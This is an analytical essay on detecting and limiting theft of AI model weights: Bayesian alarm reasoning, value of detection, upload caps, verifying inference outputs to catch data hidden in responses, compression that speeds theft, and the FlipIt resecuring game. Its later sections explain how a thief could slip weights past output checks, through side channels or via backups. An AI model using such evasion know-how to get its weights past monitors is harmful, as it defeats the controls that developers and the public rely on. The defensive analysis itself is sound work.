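The developer can investigate instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators would find clear signs of theft after 60% of real thefts and would wrongly think they had found them after 1% of false alarms. If they find such signs, the probability of theft rises from 9% to 86%. If they find nothing, it falls to 4%. That is still four times the 1% the developer started from, so an investigation that finds nothing should leave the developer more worried than before the alarm.

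Investigations can also be slow. Yang and colleagues found that the supercomputing centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

The result of a log review depends on what the logs record. DPP Law, an English firm, suffered a cyberattack in June 2022. According to ITPro's *Hacked law firm 'didn't think it was a data breach'*, the firm reviewed its firewall and server logs and concluded that no data had left, but the firewall logs didn't record outgoing data at the time. The attackers had taken more than 32GB. The firm learned of this only when the National Crime Agency reported that information about its clients was on the dark web, according to the ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025).

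That discovery was much stronger evidence than an ordinary alarm, because private files almost never turn up on the dark web unless someone has stolen them. In the formula, *f* is close to zero, so *d*/*f* can be very large even if only a small share of thieves publish what they take. For a developer, the equivalent would be finding an exact copy of its secret weights on someone else's server.

Strong evidence can sometimes confirm a theft, but silence can only lower its probability. Silence would rule out theft only if *d* were 100%, meaning that even the most careful thief would always leave a trace that the developer finds. And if a state keeps its copy private, the evidence that would confirm the theft may never appear.

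### When the detection rate is itself a guess

Estimating *d* is hard, especially against a state, so a precise-looking posterior may rest on a guess. But a developer can use the formula to see how much the guess matters. With a 20% prior and no false alarms, silence leaves a 17% chance of theft if *d* is 20%, and 5% if *d* is 80%.

For a single silent check, only the average estimate of *d* matters. A developer that thinks *d* is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should use 50%, which again gives an 11% chance of theft. The uncertainty matters more when the developer checks repeatedly for the same theft. If *d* is known to be 50% and the checks are independent, five silent checks reduce the chance of theft to 0.8%. If *d* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and is the same for every check, they reduce it only to 6.9%. A good detector would almost certainly have caught a theft by then, so nearly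 all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the detector is bad.

The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, raised this problem in practice. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the underwater beacons on the plane's flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later had to decide how much that silence lowered the chance that the wreckage was in the area the ships had covered. They estimated a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon within range if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together, and settled on 77%.

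They also had doubts about the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed neither had worked. In 2011 a new search found the wreckage within a week, in a high-probability part of the second map that the ships had already covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the wreck's location and the chance of beacon failure jointly. Likewise, when a detector raises no alarm, a developer should consider that the detector may be broken as well as that the model may be safe.

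Past evidence favors a low estimate of the detection rate. Stone and colleagues capped their estimates of sensor performance at 90% because manufacturers' and operators' figures had proved optimistic in past searches. In the detector tests that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply for previously unknown attacks, and states are the attackers most likely to have new methods.

A single average *d* can also hide who the remaining risk comes from. Suppose the 20% prior consists of a 15% chance of theft by criminals, whom the detectors catch 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of theft by a state, which they catch 10% of the time. If there is no alarm, the total chance of theft falls to 7%, but only because theft by criminals has become less likely. Of the original 1,000 developers, 860 get no alarm, and a state has robbed 45 of them, so the chance of theft by a state rises slightly, from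 5% to 5.2%.

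## What that information is worth to a developer

A developer that puts the chance of theft at 11% still has to decide what to do. If it would take the same action at 2% and at 70%, it has gained nothing from its detectors. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after seeing a signal, minus the expected result of deciding without seeing one. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a paper about the Great Barrier Reef, traces the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work at Harvard in 1961.

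In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated the value of information with a construction company bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. If the company knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid slightly less, or stay out if that bid was below its own costs. The most it should pay a spy for this information is the extra profit it expects to make by using it.

For a rational decision-maker acting alone, information never has negative value, because it can always be ignored. Its value is zero exactly when it can't affect the decision. *Uncertainty and Denial* notes that real people often want information that won't change what they do. A board may badly want to know whether a state has its weights, but on this definition finding out justifies spending only if the answer would lead to a different decision.

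### Decisions that suspicion could change

A developer that suspects a theft might do several things that it otherwise wouldn't:

- Evict the intruder. Cancelling credentials also locks out engineers.
- Rebuild systems from a known clean state, which may interrupt training.
- Tell the government. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers must report the exfiltration of weights within 15 days of discovering it, or of learning facts that would make a reasonable person believe it had happened.
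- Change its release plans. Withholding a model to keep its abilities from hostile states achieves less if one of them already has a copy.
- Prepare for misuse, for example by warning software companies about attacks that the stolen model could help carry out.

All of these cost something if there was no theft, which is why it helps to know.

Other measures are worth taking whether or not a model has been stolen. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release and used it with partners to find and close security vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In June 2026 the company said that many other AI companies might have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Closing the vulnerabilities was therefore worthwhile even if no one had stolen Mythos. Anthropic makes a similar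 argument for defences against biological threats, such as stockpiled respirators, which also protect against natural outbreaks. Developers don't need evidence of a theft to justify starting such measures, though it might be a reason to hurry them.

### The response threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that responding costs $10 million and averts $40 million of harm if a theft has occurred, but none otherwise. The developer should respond if the chance of theft is above 10/40, or 25%. In general, the threshold is *K*/*A*, where *K* is the cost of the response and *A* is the harm it averts if a theft has occurred.

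If the prior probability of theft is 20%, the detection rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a developer without the detector wouldn't respond, because it would spend $10 million to avert $8 million in losses on average. With the detector, the chance of theft is 71% after an alarm and 12% without one, so the developer should respond only to alarms. Among 100 such developers, an average of 20 would suffer a theft. The detector would catch ten of those thefts and raise four false alarms. The 14 responses would cost $140 million and avert $400 million in losses, so the detector is worth $2.6 million to each developer.

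At a prior of 30%, the developer would respond even without a detector. With one, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that a theft has occurred to 18%, so the developer can skip the response. Among 100 developers, an average of 81.5 get no alarm, and they save $815 million by not responding. But 15 of them have suffered a theft, and together they lose $600 million that a response would have saved. The net gain is $215 million, or $2.15 million per developer averaged over all 100.

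In symbols, with *p* for the prior, a detector is worth

pd(A − K) − (1 − p)fK

when *p* is below the threshold, and

(1 − p)(1 − f)K − p(1 − d)(A − K)

when it is above. If the formula gives a negative number, the developer should ignore the detector, and its value is zero. The table applies the formulas to the same example.

| Prior | Value of this detector ($ million) | Value of perfect information ($ million) |
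|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 3 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 6 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 2.15 | 7 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 |

The detector is worth most when the developer is undecided about whether to respond before it checks the detector. Even an alarm wouldn't justify the response if the prior probability of theft is below about 3%, and above about 39% the developer should respond even without an alarm.

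In the previous section's monthly example, an alarm raised the probability of theft only from 1% to 9%. That is below this threshold, so a $10 million response to every alarm would waste money. Investigating first can still make sense, because the probability rose to 86% when investigators found signs of theft. Being able to respond only in those cases is worth about $1.6 million per alarm, so the developer should investigate if an investigation costs less than that.

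Cheaper responses have lower thresholds. If cancelling credentials costs $1 million and averts $20 million, the threshold is 5%, and the 9% alarm is enough. If postponing a launch costs $60 million and averts $80 million, the threshold is 75%, so the developer should wait for the investigation. The threshold also falls if the response helps even without a theft. For example, a $10 million rebuild would have a threshold of 14% if it averted $40 million after a theft and $5 million otherwise, by removing flaws that nobody has exploited yet. If it averted $15 million without a theft, the rebuild would be worth its cost at any probability, and the detector would not affect that decision.

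How long to wait for better evidence also depends on the decision. *Sequential Decisions* states a basic theorem that if evidence can be gathered without any drawback and might change a final decision, it is strictly better to postpone the decision and look at the evidence first. Waiting has almost no drawback when the launch is still two months away, but it does when the intruder may still be copying.

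### Comparing detectors

A developer can sometimes tell which of two detectors is better without estimating priors and costs. David Blackwell showed in 1953 that every rational decision-maker will find one source of information at least as useful as another if the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that it can be reproduced by adding noise to the first. The converse also holds, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) explains. But *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) points out that many pairs can't be ranked this way.

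Suppose the developer could instead use a more sensitive detector that catches 90% of thefts but has a 30% false-alarm rate. Neither detector is a garbling of the other, and which is worth more depends on the prior probability of theft. At a prior of 10%, the sensitive detector is worth nothing and the original is worth $1.05 million. At 20%, the sensitive detector is worth slightly more, at $3 million against $2.6 million, and at 30% it is worth nearly twice as much as the original. A developer that thinks theft is fairly likely should therefore accept more false alarms to catch more thefts.

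A weak detector can be worth nothing. At a 20% prior and a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rate has to exceed about 7% before an alarm would justify a response. At a 30% prior and the same false-alarm rate, it has to exceed 26% before the developer could safely skip a response when there is no alarm. Initial spending on detection may therefore bring no return until the detector is good enough to change a decision.

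Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to ordinary computer networks. They argued that buyers should compare detectors by expected cost, which depends on the prior and the cost of each kind of mistake as well as on *d* and *f*. Their main example assumes that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, which gives a response threshold of about 0.2%. (In the $10 million example the ratio is only three, because a needless response wastes $10 million and ignoring a real theft forgoes a net $30 million.)

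They took their prior probability of intrusion from a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which 43 of a day's 660,000 network sessions were attempted intrusions. At its best setting, one of their example detectors caught 72% of intrusions and raised a false alarm in 15 of every 100,000 harmless sessions. When it raised an alarm, the chance of an intrusion was 24%, far above the threshold.

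If one false alarm costs 1 unit, ignoring every session would cost an average of about 0.033 units per session. The detector reduced this to 0.009, and adding a second, independent detector of the same quality reduced it to just under 0.003. A second detector that was worse than the first at every setting still reduced the cost to about 0.005. The second detector is worth having in each case, but it saves much less than the first.

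These results fit some attacks better than others, because Ulvila and Gaffney count an intrusion as detected only if the alarm comes before any damage, and they assume the response is immediate and effective. A developer that learns of a theft after the thief has the copy is in a much worse position.

### The recoverable share

Suppose the theft in the worked example costs the developer $1 billion. Better prevention that cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10% saves $100 million on average. The detector saves $2.6 million, and even perfect information would save only $6 million. The prevention could cost far more than the detector, so these figures alone don't determine which is the better buy. But they do show that a detector that comes too late saves little, even if it is cheap.

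The gap is so large because the recoverable share, θ, is small. This is the fraction of the loss from theft that the developer can still avert once it notices the intrusion. In this example a response averts $40 million of a $1 billion loss, so θ is 4%. For stolen payment cards θ can be high because the bank can cancel the cards, but a developer can't disable a stolen copy of its weights.

The harm averted is θ times the loss, but a higher θ makes a detector more valuable only if the developer needs an alarm in order to respond, perhaps because it wouldn't otherwise know which machines to clean or which employee to suspect. If it can carry out the same response at any time for the same price, a high θ is a reason to respond without waiting for an alarm. The table keeps the prior at 20%, the loss at $1 billion and the cost of a response at $10 million.

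| θ | This detector, if a response needs an alarm ($ million) | Perfect detector, if a response needs an alarm ($ million) | This detector, if the developer can respond at any time ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 2.6 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 98 | 0 |
| 100% | 98.6 | 198 | 0 |

If the developer can respond only after an alarm, the detector's value rises almost in proportion to θ, but even a perfect detector is worth more than halving the chance of theft only if θ is above 51%. In the last column, the detector stops being useful at a θ somewhere between 4% and 10%, because the response threshold falls below 12%, the chance of theft when there is no alarm. Above that point, the developer should respond whether or not there is an alarm.

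A real developer is probably somewhere between these cases. It can rebuild everything without evidence of an intruder, but that costs more than cleaning the machines an alarm points to, and it may miss how the intruder got in. A detector is therefore valuable partly because it makes the response cheaper and better targeted. A log that shows which account copied the file is worth more than a yes or no about whether a theft happened.

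A similar fraction appears in one of the earliest economic models of intrusion detection, in Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan's *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (2002). In the model, a firm can pay investigators to check a user's activity, with or without an alarm to guide them. If they find an intrusion, the firm recovers a fixed fraction of the damage. When a check costs more than it could recover, the firm never checks, so the detector is worth nothing to it. This is always the case when the fraction is zero, as it is on the pessimistic view of stolen weights.

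In the model, a detector can also sometimes raise the firm's total losses. Hackers choose how often to attack, and in some cases they settle on a rate that makes checking the logs barely worthwhile for the firm. With a detector, the firm has more reason to believe that quiet logs mean no attack, so hackers can attack more often before checking those logs becomes worthwhile. The rule that information can't hurt doesn't apply here because it assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response. A better detector does harm in a narrower range of cases.

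This danger may matter less for weights. The hackers in the model compare a fixed reward with legal penalties and embarrassment, but a state agency has little to fear from prosecution. A developer could still make the same mistake by installing a mediocre detector and cutting back on manual reviews because it raises few alarms.

### Benefits beyond the stolen model

The worked example may undervalue detection, because it counts only harm from the model that the thief has already copied. If the intruder is still inside, the developer's next model is also at risk, and so are models it never meant to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains exploratory models for internal use only, including one stronger than those it had released.

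Suppose an intruder who stays has a 50% chance of copying the next model, which would cost the developer another $1 billion, and half of evicted intruders get back in. Eviction then averts an average of $250 million in losses, on top of the original $40 million. If the developer acts only after an alarm, the detector is now worth $27.6 million instead of $2.6 million. That is still much less than the $100 million from halving the chance of theft, but the detector could easily return more per dollar spent.

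The assumption that half of them return is a guess and may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild and redeploy its tools automatically whenever security products detected them. Removing the tools without closing the way in would delay such an intruder only briefly.

The argument from future models also supports acting without an alarm. With $290 million at stake, a $10 million response is worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is above 3.4%. That threshold is low enough that the developer should rebuild, if it can, even when no alarm has sounded. The value of detection then depends on how much more an untargeted rebuild costs than a targeted one, and on how well an untargeted rebuild works against an intruder nobody has located.

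Governments also benefit greatly when a theft is detected. A government that knows a rival state has a particular model can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, revise its estimate of that state's abilities and look for the same intruder at other companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a partial precedent, the September advisory on distillation, in which the agencies publicly named the companies they accused.

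Suppose a report costs $5 million in total and, if the theft is real, lets the government avert $100 million of harm to other people. At the original 20% prior, reporting every alarm is worth $9.3 million, more than three times what the detector is worth to the developer alone. A report is justified whenever the chance of a real theft exceeds 5%, so an alarm that is 9% likely to be real would justify one, although most such reports would be mistaken.

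The developer has little reason to count that $9.3 million, because it pays for the detector and bears most of the embarrassment while others get the benefit. A duty to report could further discourage detection, since a company that never notices a theft has nothing to report. Anthropic's proposal would reduce this problem by keeping the reports out of public records and by separately requiring developers to maintain a security program and test it regularly. If governments want developers to buy as much detection as would benefit the public, they may have to require it or help pay for it.

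## Detecting a theft before the copying is finished

An alarm is worth much more if it comes while the thief is still copying. In the earlier example, a response after the theft prevented only $40 million of a $1 billion loss. Stopping the copying partway could prevent nearly all of the loss, because an incomplete set of weights is usually worth far less.

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered a way to work out when a defender can do this. A system is secure if

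P > D + R,

where *P* is protection time (how long the defences hold an attacker up), *D* is detection time and *R* is response time. People who guard buildings already thought in these terms. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, covers working out how long guards take to respond and how long each layer of a building's defences delays an intruder.

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery store with a plate glass window. The window offers no protection, so *P* is zero. The sensors detect a break-in within a second, but the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. The store is exposed for 121 seconds, so its owner has to work out how much a gang could steal in that time. In a similar example for a computer network, detection takes ten seconds, while telling the staff, getting someone to the machine and fixing the problem takes nine minutes. But telling the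 staff can take as long as 64 hours, the time between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday.

Schwartau advised companies to assume that *P*, the time their computer defences will hold, is zero, because nobody can measure it. Model weights are a partial exception, because the thief has to move a very large file and the developer can estimate how long that takes.

### Limiting the data that can leave

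For weights, protection time is roughly the size of the file after compression, divided by the rate at which the thief can send data out. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 1 terabyte (TB) in 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take nine days. (Breaking in and finding the weights takes extra time.)

A developer can therefore gain time to detect a theft by capping outgoing data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that the cap could be surprisingly low, because a company's best model may not produce much more data in its lifetime than its own weights contain. If customers wanted vastly more text from a model than it was trained on, the company would probably have done better to train a stronger model.

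A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Under the training recipe that Redwood Research assumes, it would be trained on about 20 trillion tokens. If it also generated 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime, at about 17 bits each, its output would total about 42 TB, or 21 times the size of the weights. Redwood Research hoped that compression could reduce the output to 0.1 bits per token. The total would then be 250 GB, an eighth of the size of the weights, and a thief couldn't get the whole model out even by taking over every outgoing message.

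Redwood Research estimated a 25% chance that upload limits would be a cheap way to force thieves to bypass physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. It considered the ratio of output to model size the main uncertainty, and developers keep the relevant figures private.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments on how far a model's output can shrink. Lossless compression cut chat responses to about a tenth of their size, and having the model first rewrite its answer briefly cut them to about 3%. In the most extreme scheme, the strong model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers, and a weaker model outside writes the reply. On the harder benchmarks, the weaker model then solved only 7% to 38% of the problems that it had failed and the strong model had solved, so customers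 would notice the drop in quality.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a physical limit on the connections out of the areas that hold the weights, so that the limit works even if every other measure fails. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, a problem the draft lists as an open question.

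A developer with customers can't set the cap to zero, though, and a thief may be able to use some of what it allows.

### Checking the answers

An intruder who controls the servers that answer customers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide such thefts by speed:

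- Fast: the copying finishes before people can intervene, for example because thousands of servers each leak a small part.
- Intermediate: it takes days or weeks, so a security team has a chance to stop it.
- Slow: it takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

Their method is meant to force thieves into the slow category. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, it can run the same prompt again on a trusted server and should get almost exactly the same response. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed this comparison in *DiFR* (2025) so that AI providers and their customers could check that a model had run correctly. The comparison also reveals responses that someone has altered to carry data.

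The developer logs every prompt, response and seed, and an isolated server rechecks a random sample. Checking a response takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all its tokens at once. The sample can be small. If 1% of responses carry stolen data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Even honest reruns differ slightly, because rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. About 2% of tokens in the experiments could change this way. The checker has to tolerate these differences, and a thief can hide information only in the differences it tolerates. Each position in a response can carry at most one bit if the checker would accept two tokens there, and nothing if it would accept only one. Adding up these limits over the whole response gives an upper limit on what a thief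 could leak without being flagged, whatever method the thief used.

For the largest model Rinberg and colleagues tested, with 30 billion parameters, the ceiling on what a thief could send was below 0.5% of what they could send otherwise. At that ceiling, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. A real thief would probably take even longer.

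This result assumes that the checking server is free of intruders, that the logs are complete, and that the thief can neither predict which responses the server will check nor influence the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the protection weakens sharply if the thief can influence those numbers.

### An alarm that can run indefinitely

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, sounding the alarm at the first token in the most serious category. The rule raised a false alarm on almost every stream of honest traffic within 250 responses, and it missed every attack by the less informed of their two simulated attackers. A developer could avoid the false alarms by withholding flagged responses and generating them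 again, but would then have to check every response before sending it.

The new test, published in October 2026, combines evidence across many responses. The developer first measures how often honest responses contain mismatches, including large ones that rounding can't easily explain. The test then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after a response with such a mismatch, and falls after a response without one.

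Suppose at most 10% of honest responses contain a certain kind of mismatch. At the largest step the test allows, the score is multiplied by 5.5 when a response contains the mismatch and by 0.5 when it doesn't. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 200, and the chance of honest traffic causing this is at most one in 200, however long the test runs. Adding 0.5% for errors in the initial measurement brings the chance of any false alarm to at most 1% over an unlimited period. The monthly detector in the earlier example, with its 5% false-alarm rate, would raise a false alarm about every 20 months.

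Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models against an attacker who couldn't see the seed and one who could. The second attacker leaked data at three different rates. Legitimate traffic never set off an alarm.

| Model | Without the seed: median responses before the alarm | With the seed: share caught within 250 responses, from slowest to fastest leak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
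| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The test detected the attacker who lacked the seed every time. At the leak rates and response lengths in the experiments, that attacker would have sent out less than 100 bytes by the time of the median alarm, a tiny fraction of a terabyte.

Running a separate test on each of 10,000 servers could produce up to 100 false alarms. The developer could prevent most of these by raising the alarm threshold from 200 to 2 million. Since the score grows exponentially during a detectable attack, the alarm would take only about three times as long to go off.

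The results for the better-informed attacker look much worse, but even the missed attacks were slow. The fastest attack that the test mostly missed leaked about 0.046 bits per token. At 1,000 GB of text a day and 4.5 bytes per token, it would take about two years to leak 1 TB.

The test might also do better in regular use, because the experiments measured the normal rate of mismatches from only 125 honest responses per model. With so few, a kind of mismatch that never appeared could still occur in up to 5.6% of honest responses, and the test has to allow for that. With 100,000 responses, that upper limit would be below 0.01%. More data wouldn't help where honest mismatches are common, as they were on the two models where the test did worst.

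The initial measurement also has to come from a period when the servers were clean. If the intruder was already leaking data at the same rate, the test would treat the leak as normal.

### A smaller copy takes less time

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief can't compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is too optimistic. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, which limits how much they can compress them. A thief can compress a model much further and repair some of the damage with additional training, for far less than it would cost to train a model from scratch.

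Researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller, though their paper reports 16 times. After repair training, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, but that model got only a twentieth as much repair training.

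Brown and colleagues suggest that compression of 100 times or more may be possible for larger models, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found that heavily compressed weights from a 70-billion-parameter model stayed numerically close to the originals, but they didn't test whether the model still worked. A developer may also have already compressed the file, which would leave a thief less to gain from compressing it further.

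The table applies both compression levels to a 1 TB model. The rows without checks assume the thief can use all the outgoing traffic, and the rows with checks use Rinberg and colleagues' 200-fold slowdown.

| Outgoing traffic | No compression | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB a day, no checks | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 100 GB a day, no checks | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
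| 1,000 GB a day, responses checked | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 100 GB a day, responses checked | 2,000 days | 125 days | 20 days |

The developer has to serve a tenth as much text to get from the third row to the fourth. Compressing its responses wouldn't be enough, because the checks limit how much a thief can hide in each token, and compression doesn't change the number of tokens.

The time needed to steal a model also depends on the kind of output users receive. Brown and colleagues modelled the theft of a 3.6 TB model through 200,000 fake or compromised user accounts. If users received only text, the theft would take 6,000 days, or about 190 with the weights compressed 32-fold. If each user also received one image a day, it would take about 118 days, or less than four with compression. A developer might therefore want to keep image and video generation away from the servers that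 hold its most valuable weights.

Making the weights harder to compress is less promising. Brown and colleagues tried it and raised the size of the compressed file by only 3% to 10%, which would lengthen the theft by about the same percentage.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

If the thief in the same model has a fixed 0.1% chance of being discovered each day, the uncompressed text-only theft would almost certainly fail, but the compressed one would succeed 83% of the time. At a 1% daily chance, the compressed theft would succeed only 15% of the time. These daily rates are guesses, and Brown and colleagues note that their model leaves out the extra risk a thief takes by moving faster.

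The next table uses the same kind of calculation for a range of detectors. It assumes that the developer needs one day to respond and has the same chance each day of noticing the thief.

| Time needed to copy the weights | Average detection time 10 days | 60 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 days | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12.5 days | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| 125 days | nearly 100% | 87% | 46% |
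| 200 days | nearly 100% | 96% | 63% |

In *When to Invest in Security*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) calculated an average of 198 days for 150 older malware and hacking incidents, which is close to the last column. They found exact times for both the first data loss and the discovery in only four incidents, and in all four the loss came first.

The percentages cover only thefts that the developer's detectors can detect. If 30% of thefts are invisible to every detector, each percentage falls to 70% of its stated value.

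Extra spending on detectors helps most against the medium-length thefts in the table. Cutting the average detection time from 60 days to 30 raises the chance of stopping a 12.5-day theft from 17% to 32%. The chance rises only from 2% to 3% for a two-day theft, and it was already 96% for a 200-day theft.

Slowing the copying can also make a detector much more valuable. The detector in the earlier example was worth $2.6 million when it caught only completed thefts. Suppose it takes an average of 60 days to notice a theft, and stopping the copying saves the full $1 billion. If the developer can respond only after an alarm, the detector is worth about $19 million when copying takes 12.5 days and $86 million when it takes 125 days.

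Detection can stop a theft only if the developer responds before the copying is finished. If the thief needs two days and nobody reads the alarms over a 64-hour weekend, even instant detection may not help. An automatic response can fix this, for example by cutting off outgoing traffic until someone has investigated. If a pause costs $1 million and would save a $1 billion model, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above 0.1%, so the developer should accept a lot of false alarms.

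### Slowing a thief down is a form of prevention

A detector can protect the weights without sounding an alarm. A thief who knows that leaking more than 5 GB a day would be detected has to stay below that rate, so the detector works like a daily cap of 5 GB. If the developer retires the model and deletes it from the servers before the copying is finished, the thief never gets the rest.

How much a delay prevents depends on how quickly the model loses value. Suppose, as an invented example, that a stolen model loses half its value to the thief every six months. A thief who finishes copying in 12.5 days still gets 95% of the value. One who takes 200 days gets 47%, and one who takes 2,000 days gets almost nothing. A delay of several months therefore helps mainly by giving other detectors time to work, while a delay of several years can defeat the theft by itself.

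A developer that judged such a detector by how many thieves it caught would see no return, because the thieves it held back would never have set it off.

The detector deters only thieves who want to avoid being noticed. A state that expects to finish before anyone can respond may not care about an alarm. Without checks, a thief could copy out the compressed model in the table in 1.5 hours, so overnight checks would come too late. That speed requires taking over every response, which would be hard to hide because customers would get nonsense, but a thief who used a tenth of the traffic would still need only 15 hours. To stop a thief in a hurry, the developer needs a hard cap or an automatic cut-off.

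### Ways around the checks

Response checks cover only the text that a model sends to its users, and thieves have other routes:

- Insiders: an employee with valid credentials could copy the weights to outside storage without touching the servers that answer customers.
- Physical access: someone could carry a drive out of the building. Redwood Research proposes a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves.
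- Backups: these hold the same weights, often under different protection. Encryption helps, but the key is so small that no bandwidth limit would stop it from leaking.
- Training clusters: a model in training isn't answering customers, so there are no responses to replay. Training across several sites also involves huge transfers between them, which could hide a theft.
- Side channels: a thief could encode data in something other than the text, such as the timing of messages.

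A cap can cover several of these routes, but only if it limits the combined data leaving every place that holds the weights. A limit on each server achieves little if 10,000 servers can each leak a different piece. Similarly, if ten data centres hold the model and each can send out 100 GB a day, a thief who controls all ten can take 1,000 GB a day and finish copying the weights in a tenth of the time it would take from one.

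Redwood Research also points out that an intruder with enough control could secretly run the model on the developer's own machines without copying the weights. This is less harmful than stealing them, because the developer can end it by evicting the intruder, but a bandwidth cap would do little to prevent it.

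## Games of stealthy takeover and periodic resecuring

If a developer rebuilds its servers from clean copies and replaces every credential, any intruder should lose access, even one the developer never noticed. Resecuring this way is expensive, so the developer has to decide how often to do it.

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised *FlipIt*, a game between a defender and an attacker, to study this decision. Three of them worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered a well-known breach.

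### How the game works

Each player has a button. Pressing it costs a fixed amount and gives the player control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Neither player sees the other press. A player finds out who was in control only by pressing, and pressing while already in control wastes the money. Each player's benefit is the share of time it is in control, minus what it spends on pressing.

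The game measures costs in time. If the defender's reset cost, *k*₀, is 1 day, a reset costs as much as one day of control is worth to the defender. The attacker's cost, *k*₁, works the same way.

Suppose both players act at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. The defender resets α₀ times a day and the attacker attacks α₁ times a day. If the defender acts at least as often as the attacker, the chance of an attack between two resets is α₁/α₀. An attack comes halfway through the interval on average, so the attacker is in control for α₁/(2α₀) of the time. The benefits are:

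- Defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀
- Attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁

If the attacker acts more often, the defender is in control for α₀/(2α₁) of the time and the attacker for the rest.

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own rate. When resets cost less than attacks (*k*₀ < *k*₁), this happens at

α₀ = 1/(2k₁) and α₁ = k₀/(2k₁²).

For example, if *k*₀ = 1 day and *k*₁ = 1.5 days, the defender resets every 3 days and the attacker attacks every 4.5 days. The attacker is in control for a third of the time, but its attacks cost as much as that control is worth, so its benefit is zero. The defender is in control for two-thirds of the time and spends the equivalent of one-third on resets, so its benefit is 1/3. Whenever resets cost less than attacks, the defender's benefit is 1 − *k*₀/*k*₁ and the attacker's is zero. If resets cost more than attacks, the defender's benefit is zero.

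### Driving the attacker out

Since the attacker only breaks even in equilibrium, slightly more frequent resets make attacking unprofitable. An attack at a random moment gives the attacker, on average, at most half the interval between resets. If the interval is shorter than 2k₁, the attacker gains less than the attack costs and does best by giving up.

In the example, a defender that resets slightly more often than every three days drives the attacker out and keeps control all the time. Its benefit is then close to 2/3, twice what it gets in equilibrium. This isn't an equilibrium because, once the attacker has left, the defender could save money by resetting less often, and the attacker would return. The defender therefore has to commit to its rate and make sure the attacker knows it. Van Dijk and colleagues show that this is the best policy if an attack costs at least about 54% as much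 as a reset. If attacks are cheaper, the defender does better to reset rarely and accept that the attacker will usually be in control.

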